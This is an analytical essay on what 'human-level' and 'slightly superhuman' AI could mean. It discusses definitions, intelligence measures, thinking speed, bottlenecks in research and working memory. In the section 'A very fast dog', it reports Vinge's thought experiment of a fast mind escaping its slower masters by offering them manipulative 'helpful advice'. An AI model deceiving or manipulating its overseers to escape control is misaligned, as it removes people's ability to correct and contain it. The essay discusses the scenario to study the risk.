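# Would a human-level AI be impressive? What "slightly above human" intelligence could mean in practice

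## What "human-level" and "slightly above human" mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a person. Developers usually call this goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. People describe AI between these two levels as "slightly smarter than a human", usually without saying what the extra intelligence would consist of.

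Many researchers expect human-level AI to change almost everything, although the world already contains about eight billion human-level minds. Adding one more person, even a gifted one, changes very little outside a family and perhaps a workplace. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, think AI of this kind could radically change work, science, politics and culture, though they allow that its effects may be no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Guesses about slightly superhuman AI vary just as widely. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, leaves open whether superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI.

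Some of this disagreement is about how the world works, but much of it arises because "human-level" has several meanings and "slightly above" has no fixed size.

### Which person, which tasks, at what price

The person in "human-level" may be a median adult or an expert. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale in 2023, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out in a table. On this scale, a system is "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" once it outperforms everyone. The word "skilled" matters because the median practising lawyer, for example, knows far more law than the median adult. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, compare AI with a broader group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard.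 The same system could therefore be above human level by one of these standards and below it by another.

Definitions also differ in how many tasks the AI must do. Under one common definition, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes from expert surveys, the AI must do most human professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, gives a much stricter definition from two other surveys, in which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

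Taken strictly, a "human-level" AI is what most people would call extremely superhuman, though the phrase suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing. Katja Grace (2015) explained why in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. The skills of AI systems improve at different rates, so if a machine counts as human-level only when it has the full set of human skills, most of its skills will have had years to improve past human level by the time theslowest one gets there. Grace pointed out that a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been far better than any person at arithmetic.

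Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and treat beating the human median on all ten as one milestone for an AI system. Most people would miss this milestone, because they fall below the median on at least one faculty. If the faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would beat all ten medians. The faculties do correlate, so the real share is higher, but it must be below half. A system that reached a second milestone, the 99th percentile on all ten, would be ahead of nearly everyone overall.

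Under a looser standard, an AI is human-level if it is roughly competitive with a person, better at some things and worse at others. AI Impacts found this standard hard to define precisely. Companies already pay more for some machines than for an employee, and in that sense a microscope might be superhuman.

The last ambiguity is whether "human-level" includes a limit on cost. AI Impacts distinguishes an AI that can do what a person does at any cost from one that can do it for what a person costs. A machine that did one person's job for $10 billion a year would be a scientific landmark, but it wouldn't replace any workers. Grace thought the expensive version could plausibly come years before the affordable one, and that people confuse the two because they don't have separate names. The gap may close fairly quickly. Genewein and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate that better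 hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If that rate held, the $10 billion machine would cost $100,000 a year after just over eight years.

The weaker sense of "human-level" is the useful one for judging small advantages. In this sense, an AI is human-level if it does most tasks about as well as a person. The kind of person (median or expert) and the price are stated separately.

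### Why "slightly above" has no fixed size

A runner who goes from 10 to 11 kilometres an hour is 10% faster. This percentage is meaningful because zero means standing still, each kilometre per hour is the same amount as every other, and the measurement doesn't depend on how fast other people run. IQ lacks these properties. Test designers chose to set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. About 84% of people score below 115, which is one SD above the mean. The percentage difference between two IQ scores depends on the scale the designers chose. An IQ of 110 is 10% above the average score, but on a scale with a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, the same performance would score about 567, or 13% above average.

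In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the psychologist Richard Haier (2014) criticizes studies that claim to have raised people's intelligence by training. He points out that a person with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2%, but is not 30% smarter than a person with an average IQ of 100. Such percentages would make sense only on a ratio scale, and none exists for intelligence. Haier describes IQ as an interval scale, on which equal gaps should represent equal differences in intelligence, but he also warns that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* takes the stricter view that the scores are ordinal at best, meaning that they rank people without measuring how far apart they are.

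Moving from an IQ of 100 to 115 takes a person past about 34% of the population, while moving from 130 to 145 takes a person past about 2%. The scores don't show whether the second move is a smaller or larger gain in ability. "10% more intelligent" is therefore undefined, and "slightly above human" could mean a small change in rank, in score or in what a mind gets done. How much the differences between people matter in practice depends on how wide the human range is on a scale that includes other animals and machines.

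Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply the missing quantity in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many different environments, and turn it into a sum. An agent π (a person, an animal or a program) takes actions in an environment μ, which returns observations and rewards. The rewards over a whole run can never add up to more than 1. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's universal intelligence is

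Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded rewards. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits counts for 1/1,024 and one that needs 20 bits for about a millionth. The weighting builds in Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief.

This measure gives a single number that does not depend on how anyone else performs, and it ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that tallies which actions have led to reward in the past scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the best expected future reward, gets the highest score.

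The measure has serious drawbacks for identifying "slightly above human" intelligence. No one can compute K exactly, and the ranking of two agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall, and wondered whether humans, whose brains largely serve human senses, would score much above some learning algorithms. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link to decision-making across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simple environments also dominate the sum, so a tiny difference in Υ might correspond to an enormous difference in practice. Two agents that both handle simple problems well would have similar totals even if only one could solve hard scientific problems.

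The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and deny that any single scale could measure intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they start from nearly the same idea of intelligence as the use of information to achieve goals in environments. But there are vastly many goals and environments, and they see no neutral way to weight them. For any formula that gives a mind a score of 3.56, an equally plausible formula gives it a very different score. They call a mind with the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and capable within one domain of both deep insight and errors that few people would make. They therefore warn against inferring from an AI's high IQ score that it has the wider abilities that tend to accompany such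 a score in people, or from a ridiculous mistake that it lacks them, just as optical illusions don't show that humans are stupid.

Their argument seems right about overall scores, but a system that does better than another on every task is still more capable, however one weights the tasks. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and machines, uses this idea. It calls an AI "supercompetent" when it beats every human in every productive domain, and "minimal AGI" when its profile of abilities matches the average profile of some mix of human staff. Most real systems fit neither description neatly.

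Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe models that perform like experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. The best AI systems in December 2026 are jagged to a degree that would have been hard to imagine in a person. The feats that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet such systems still make mistakes on elementary questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 of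 them, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail ordinary easy questions. The strengths and weaknesses follow a fairly consistent pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates that factual memory, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities across the systems it covers, and that planning, instrumental reasoning and keeping track of unseen objects are among the weakest.

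### Different ways to be better

Even if there is no single amount of intelligence to add, an AI could be more intelligent than humans in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises it. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster. The guide compares these types to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake sooner, making more cakes or making better ones.

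Bostrom also distinguishes what each form can do directly from what it can do indirectly. A fast mind is directly suited to a long chain of reasoning in which each step needs the one before, while a crowd is suited to searching a million separate documents. Their indirect reach is the same, because any of them could in time build the others.

The indirect argument is much less informative about small advantages. A mind that thinks twice as fast as a person may well reach superintelligence indirectly, but so may people, who are trying to build it now. Genewein and colleagues ran into this problem when they defined their terms, because if humans may use any tool they can invent, they can match a superintelligence on any task by first inventing one.

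They get around this by limiting the tools. They define AGI as a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them and finish in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would outdo 200,000 person-years of work within one year. They place universal AI, the theoretical limit that AIXI represents, above ASI.

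This is a very high bar, and it leaves a wide gap between Genewein and colleagues' AGI and their ASI. They note that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, and no higher, would fall in this gap and would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They see no need for finer distinctions there, but a "slightly superhuman" AI would also fall in the gap, and it could be well inside it and still be far from matching a research field.

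They also list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve:

- **Input and output:** today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing:** more computing power can speed up a chain of thought or run more lines of thought side by side.
- **Working memory and memorisation:** both can be far larger than a person's.
- **Substrate independence:** an AI can move to a newer or more efficient computer.
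- **Lossless replication:** an operator can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, and can pause or restore it.
- **Sharing of experience:** what one copy learns, others can take over directly.

All six items on the list concern how fast, how much or how many, not better judgement, so a mediocre thinker could have them all. Genewein and colleagues discuss how AI might come to think better, through larger models, new designs and AI research done by AI, but they leave open whether extra computing power produces better ideas at a good rate.

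They are more confident about the supply of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5 times, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithms improve 3 times, which multiplies to 11.25, and they round down. If all of that growth went into running more copies of one fixed system, ten copies would become a million in five years. Larger models and research would take much of it, but a small advantage in numbers still may not stay small for long.

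### Five advantages, two sizes and three tests

Five kinds of advantage cover most of what "smarter than a human" could mean: speed, copies, better thinking, memory, and effort. Speed is easy to separate from the rest. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, though they add that an AI that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Copies correspond to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, and better thinking to his quality form. Memory and effort are separate because a mind could have more of either without being faster or having better ideas. The table gives a small and a large step for each advantage, starting from a human-level AI.

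| Advantage | What increases | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | How quickly one mind gets through steps that must follow one another | 2 times | 100 times |
| Working memory | The information a mind can hold and manipulate at one moment | One more item | Thousands of items |
| Effort | The thought a mind gives to each problem | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| Copies | Throughput, the total thinking done per hour by all copies together | 10 copies | 1 million copies |
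| Quality of thinking | How good the ideas and judgements are, with speed, memory and number of copies held fixed | 1 SD | 6 SD |

The sizes are round numbers, but the larger ones are big advantages. At 100 times human speed, a year of thought takes less than four days. Thinking 10,000 times as long about a one-hour problem means about five working years of thought. A million copies do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. A mind can also trade one advantage for another. If it runs at 100 times human speed, it can finish early or use the same hours to think 100 times as long.

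The first four rows have natural units. Twice the speed means the same thing for any mind, and so does ten times the number of copies. Quality has no such unit, so the SD of the human population is used as a stand-in, with all the weaknesses of IQ. Someone one SD above the median is brighter than 84% of people. Someone six SDs above would be about one in a billion, or one of eight people alive today, if ability followed the normal curve that far. Six SDs above an expert who is already two SDs above the median is a level that no one in history would be expected to have reached, so the number is an extrapolation and no longer compares the AI with any real person.

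A capability gain can take three forms. The AI may do the same task sooner or more cheaply, do a task that was out of reach before, or have a larger effect on the world. A gain of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose an AI helps a team of chemists look for a new drug. Reading the existing research in an hour instead of a month would be a gain of the first kind, and proposing a molecule that the chemists would never have found would be a gain of the second. The third depends on whether more patients recover, and for that the drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years no matter how fast the AI reads.

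## Thinking faster

Serial speed matters because much thinking consists of steps that must follow one another. A programmer, for example, can't fix a fault before finding it. Faster thinking also raises throughput, the amount of work done in a given time. Adding copies raises throughput too, but it doesn't speed up work that has to be done in sequence. A hundred translators can translate a hundred letters in the time one of them needs for a single letter, but no letter is finished any sooner. One translator who thinks 100 times as fast also finishes the hundred letters in that time, and has the first one ready in a hundredth of it.

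### How fast AI systems think now

People often argue that an AI would think at least ten million times as fast as a person because computer chips are that much faster than brain cells. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock of a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay on AI hardware, explains why this is wrong. A chip's clock sets the pace of its smallest operations, and a useful step takes many of them. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.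 A typical model might have 100 layers with two multiplications in each, and each multiplication can start only when the previous one finishes. Each token (a word or part of a word) then takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds. At that rate, the model can write about 50 tokens a second in sequence, and the chip ticks about 28 million times per token.

The firing rate of synapses is just as poor a guide, because a brain has a vast number of them working at once. The essay uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as the H100, Nvidia's newest AI chip at the time. But this compares total throughput, so it doesn't give the ratio of serial speeds either.

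It is more useful to compare what people and machines produce. According to one estimate in the discussion beneath *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an AI generating 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words a second, while a person typing quickly writes perhaps one. By the same estimate, computers multiply long numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, so the ratio depends heavily on the task. These figures are for chips of the H100's generation, and later hardware can do better.

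A model's writing speed can also overstate how fast it thinks. If it writes 20 times as fast as a person but needs 10 times as many steps to reach the answer, it is only twice as fast. An AI can also match people on a task but take longer. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play at the level of the top human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. Removing layers from a language model makes it faster but makes its answers worse.

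Completion times for whole projects are even harder to interpret. A programmer who finished 100 lines a day would have needed about 20 years to translate the 500,000-line program that an AI translated in under two weeks. But developers can divide such a job among many copies of a model, so the completion time may reflect the number of copies as much as the speed of each one.

Much higher serial speeds look physically possible. An engineer in the same discussion argued that a chip with a separate circuit for each connection in the network could run a model about a million times as fast as the brain. The engineer estimated that this would take over 300,000 times as much silicon as usual. Another participant objected that signals would take too long to cross a machine that size. Neither the silicon requirement nor the signal delay rules out running a model 100 times as fast as the brain.

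### A very fast dog

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs fast, while "strong superhumanity" is more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. Vinge found strong superhumanity hard to describe exactly, but thought it was profoundly different from the weak kind.

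Vinge thought that even the weak kind could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited access to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge argued that over a few years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think.

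Vinge illustrated the limits of speed by asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He evidently thought not, although he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. He believed that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, and that many speculations about superintelligence relied too much on the weak kind.

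A dog can't read, write down what it has learned or work through an argument, and thinking faster wouldn't give it those abilities. It is much less clear that people lack abilities that more speed couldn't supply. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge later admitted that he had no decisive argument against this, although he still intuitively disagreed.

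Vinge's account of human history also gives speed a large role. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A large enough difference in speed might therefore look like a difference in kind. But we can't separate the two in this example, because a person who plans also searches differently from evolution, which has no foresight.

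### Time, paper and patience

If intelligence were only a matter of speed, Vinge's distinction would not hold. In *Genius dogs*, a message to an online discussion group, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. His argument relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following simple rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program.

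By Church's thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. Bostrom assumed that this covers whatever a finite superintelligence does. He reasoned that any person of normal intelligence can follow a Turing machine's rules, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. A person who worked fast enough and had the right program could therefore do everything the superintelligence does. Bostrom guessed that the program might even be short enough to memorise, perhaps a simple neural network design plus a simple learning rule.

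He then extended the idea to dogs, describing how to make a canine genius. A trainer teaches 20 poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, so that together they can perform the basic operations of a Turing machine. Engineers copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer and run them at high speed. The instructions are on the tape, so no dog has to remember them. Each dog eventually gets bored and makes mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once, so the output is whatever most of them choose. The poodles could then run a program for general intelligence, or simulate the brain of a human genius.

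Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, replied the same day in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997). He argued that the program is the intelligent thing, whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the steps. He likened Bostrom's error to that of the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word.

Yudkowsky's reply seems right. The poodles play the role that transistors play in an ordinary computer, and they would understand the results no better than transistors do. Bostrom's argument does show that a person with unlimited time and paper could in principle carry out any computable feat of thought. But someone still has to find the right program, and patience in following rules doesn't help much with that. No one alive in 1900 could have written down a modern language model, even with plenty of paper and patience. Bostrom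 was partly right that the learning rule could be simple, since today's models learn by backpropagation, one of the rules he suggested. But what they learn is long. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contains 175 billion learned numbers, and reading them out at one a second would take over 5,500 years.

Time matters just as much. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a leading language model of its day needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token. Someone who did one operation a second, without sleep, would take at least 3,200 years to produce one token. At 100 times human speed, the token would still take at least 32 years, and a short sentence would take three centuries. Simulating one second of a genius's brain by hand would take 10^15 operations, or about 32 million years at normal speed. The universal-computation argument therefore applies to minds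 many billions of times faster than a person, and a mind only 2 or 100 times as fast will have to think much as it already does.

### Jobs that include waiting

Fast thought often has to wait for something slow. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and thinking takes up a share f of it. The remaining share, 1 − f, goes on things that don't speed up when the thinking does, such as experiments, deliveries and other people's replies. If thinking becomes s times as fast, it takes f/s, so the whole job takes (1 − f) + f/s. The overall speed-up is therefore

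1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow, which engineers call Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If half the job is thinking and thinking becomes 10 times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only make the job twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before.

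| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Thinking far faster than a human is of little use unless nearly all of the job is thinking. If thinking takes up half of the time a human spends on a job, a mind 10 times as fast gets most of the possible benefit, and increasing its speed to 100 times human level makes the job less than a tenth faster. If thinking takes up 99% of the time, the same increase from 10 to 100 makes the job more than five times as fast.

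Faster thinking would shorten only a small part of drug discovery. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes a test in which the company's AI model, Claude, designed proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step towards some drugs. This step has usually taken a specialist weeks or months per target, and Claude succeeded on 14 of 15. Even if the design work took no time, clinical trials would take as long as before.

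The share of work that is thinking differs widely between fields. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics and the search for better programs, where a computer can check a candidate solution almost for free. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates such differences with an economic model. In statistics and computer science, AI with current abilities would roughly double research output, and AI that automated every non-physical step would multiply it by 15 or 16 at most. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions. If the bottleneck formula applied, a ceiling of 16 would mean that about 6% of the work can't speed up. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news summary of the same work, identifies laboratory work as the limit in biology and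 chemistry.

### Working around the wait

The formula assumes that f is fixed, but a faster mind could do the job differently. Consider a ten-week project with five weeks of thinking and five weeks of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes just over five weeks. Now suppose the mind also does ten times as much thinking to choose its experiments, and so needs only half of them. What would have been 50 weeks of thinking takes half a week and the experiments take two and a half, so the project takes three weeks. That is 3.3 times as fast as the original, which exceeds the formula's limit of 2.

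*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare far more past results with proposed hypotheses than any single investigator could, which can improve the design of the next experiment. The paper also argues that AI can widen the range of ideas scientists consider, for example by generating families of theories of gravity and testing them against existing data.

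Another way to avoid the wait is to choose different problems. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped pushing Claude through his old research problems and let it find ones that suited it. The result was a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of the connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and Schwartz had to work with experts to steer the toolkit towards questions that researchers in those fields care about. Switching problems worked, but it still depended on people to judge what was worth doing.

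This reply seems right about many projects, so the limits in the table are too low where thought can replace some of the waiting. But thought can't replace all of the waiting. If doctors need to know whether patients are still healthy after five years, they can't find out in one year, however well they design the experiment.

### Slow corporations

The most detailed case for large gains from speed concerns AI research. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total computing power but very different staff. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has far less time and a smaller, weaker staff. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose researchers are all AIs. It has 50 years to work, which represent one calendar year for AIs that work 50 times as fast as people.

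| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of leading AI companies | A normal mix | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| AI chips (H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

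Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp did in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size or larger, so it should bring at least a similar gain. They conclude that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slowing researchers down would be a disaster but speeding them up would hardly help has to explain why the gains stop at human speed.

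One possible explanation is the bottleneck formula, which shows how slowing down one part of a process can hurt much more than speeding it up helps. Suppose half the time in AI research goes to thinking and half to waiting for computers. If the thinking became 50 times slower, the work would take 0.5 + 25 = 25.5 times as long, but if it became 50 times faster, the work would speed up only 1.96 times.

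Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a similar objection, using wheat as an example. A farm with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power behind it grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025 without any sign that the field works only within a narrow range of computing power per researcher. That growth was gradual, though, and researchers had time to adapt their methods. AutomatedCorp would have one chip per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that, by then, better algorithms would let experiments use much less computing power, so training a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might take only 15,000 chip-hours.

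They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and are no better at AI research than the median human practitioner, but have just as much computing power. The aliens could imagine the same three companies and wonder whether faster researchers would help. Human researchers are proof that they would. Unless people have reason to think their own position is different, they should expect a similar gain from researchers faster than themselves.

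There may be such a reason, because the aliens would know that thinking was their bottleneck. If human researchers spend half their time thinking, the aliens would spend 25 of every 25.5 hours on it, or 98%. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that anyone who believes in a bottleneck must expect SlowCorp to see different evidence, but they doubt that people can be confident about the returns to faster researchers without experiments that vary the labour. Their doubt is reasonable, because a researcher waiting for a computer is often thinking about something else, which makes the share of time spent thinking hard to measure.

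Other asymmetries could also undermine the argument. People lose time whenever they start or switch tasks, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks if this seems unfair. A few outstanding researchers may matter more than the typical ones. SlowCorp would then suffer badly from losing its best people, and AutomatedCorp would gain less from raising everyone else to their level. To allow for the losses that come with adding workers, Greenblatt and Lifland make SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, and AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger.

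The argument is a good reason not to assume that gains from speed stop just above the human level. It is a weak estimate of what speed alone would do, because AutomatedCorp also has more researchers and better ones. The factor of 50 also includes a factor of about 3 from working around the clock, which leaves less than 17 for everything else, including better coordination. According to the formula, speed alone would make research 20 times as fast only if about 97% of the work were thinking. AI companies have begun to measure how much AI accelerates their own research, and those measurements will be better evidence than any analogy.

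### Scientists with time to spare

Scientists who already use AI give some idea of what happens when part of a job speeds up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of it back into research. In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours means doing the same work in 33, which is about 1.2 times as fast.

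About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. Checking the AI's output also used up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

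This is what the bottleneck formula predicts, but the survey isn't a clean test of it. The scientists estimated how much time they saved, and Hall notes that recruitment through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. The AI also took over some tasks and supplied ideas, so it did more than speed up the work. A longer list of hypotheses is valuable if the new ones are good. Codreanu said in the interview *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the study did not look at their quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. He hoped that AI could help choose which ones to test, which would be one way to reorganise work around the wait. He also expected faster progress in computational fields, where researchers can go from idea to test without leaving the computer.

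*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The most common reason was that research tasks would take less time.

### Twice as fast and a hundred times as fast

An AI that was like a human expert but thought twice as fast would not be very impressive. It could at best halve the time a job takes, and if half the job were waiting, it would save only a quarter of the time. It would be like an expert who could work 80 hours a week without getting tired. Employers would value such a person, but a second expert would help almost as much on work that two people can share. When the H100 GPU was new, language models already wrote about 20 times as fast as a typist, but speed alone did not make them human-level, and their usefulness still depended on the quality of what they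 wrote.

Thinking 100 times faster would make a larger difference, at least for work that consists almost entirely of thought. An expert mathematician at that speed would complete a 40-year career in under five months. In ten years, an AI this fast could pursue one line of thought for the equivalent of a thousand years. No person can do that, and a succession of people could do it only by repeatedly handing the work on. The AI could therefore do work that was previously out of reach, as well as finish ordinary work far sooner. Mathematics, theoretical physics and much of programming would probably change a great deal even if a human expert could have had every idea the AI had.

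The gain would be far smaller for work that depends on the physical world or on other people. A laboratory that spends half its time waiting for experiments would work about twice as fast, or three to four times as fast if better planning let it skip half its experiments. If the AI asked a colleague a question and got the answer a day later, it would have had the equivalent of more than three months to think in the meantime.

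The gain also depends on which person the AI resembles. A median adult at 100 times human speed could fit ten years of study into about five weeks, and might become an expert in many subjects. But some people study a subject for years without becoming good at it, and thinking faster won't help if the obstacle is something other than time.

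## Holding more in mind at once

Some problems have too many parts to consider together, so they stay hard no matter how much time a person has. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one moment. People use it to keep one result in mind while they work out the next, or to remember how a long sentence began when they reach its end.

Long-term memory holds a lifetime of words, faces and facts, but almost all of them are out of mind at any given moment. Information in short-term memory lasts only about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps repeating it, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. The later term "working memory" emphasises that people reason with the information they are holding as well as store it. A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, works quite differently from working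 memory, though the two are often compared.

### Seven items or four

The usual test of short-term memory is to read out digits at one per second and ask the listener to repeat them. Most people manage about seven. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that this limit depends more on the number of items than on how much information they carry. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits of information (one bit settles one yes-or-no question), so seven digits carry about 23 bits. A word picked at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people would recall about 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each, but only two or three such words. They actually recalled about nine binary digits and about five words.

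Miller concluded that the limit applies to chunks, which are groups of items familiar enough to remember as one. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are hard to remember one by one but easy to remember as FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Chunking makes capacity hard to measure, because a person who repeats seven digits may have stored them as two or three chunks.

Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, therefore looked at experiments that make grouping difficult, for example by having people repeat a single word aloud while they memorise a list. People in these experiments remembered about four chunks on average. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who couldn't rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or a pair of words they had learned together.

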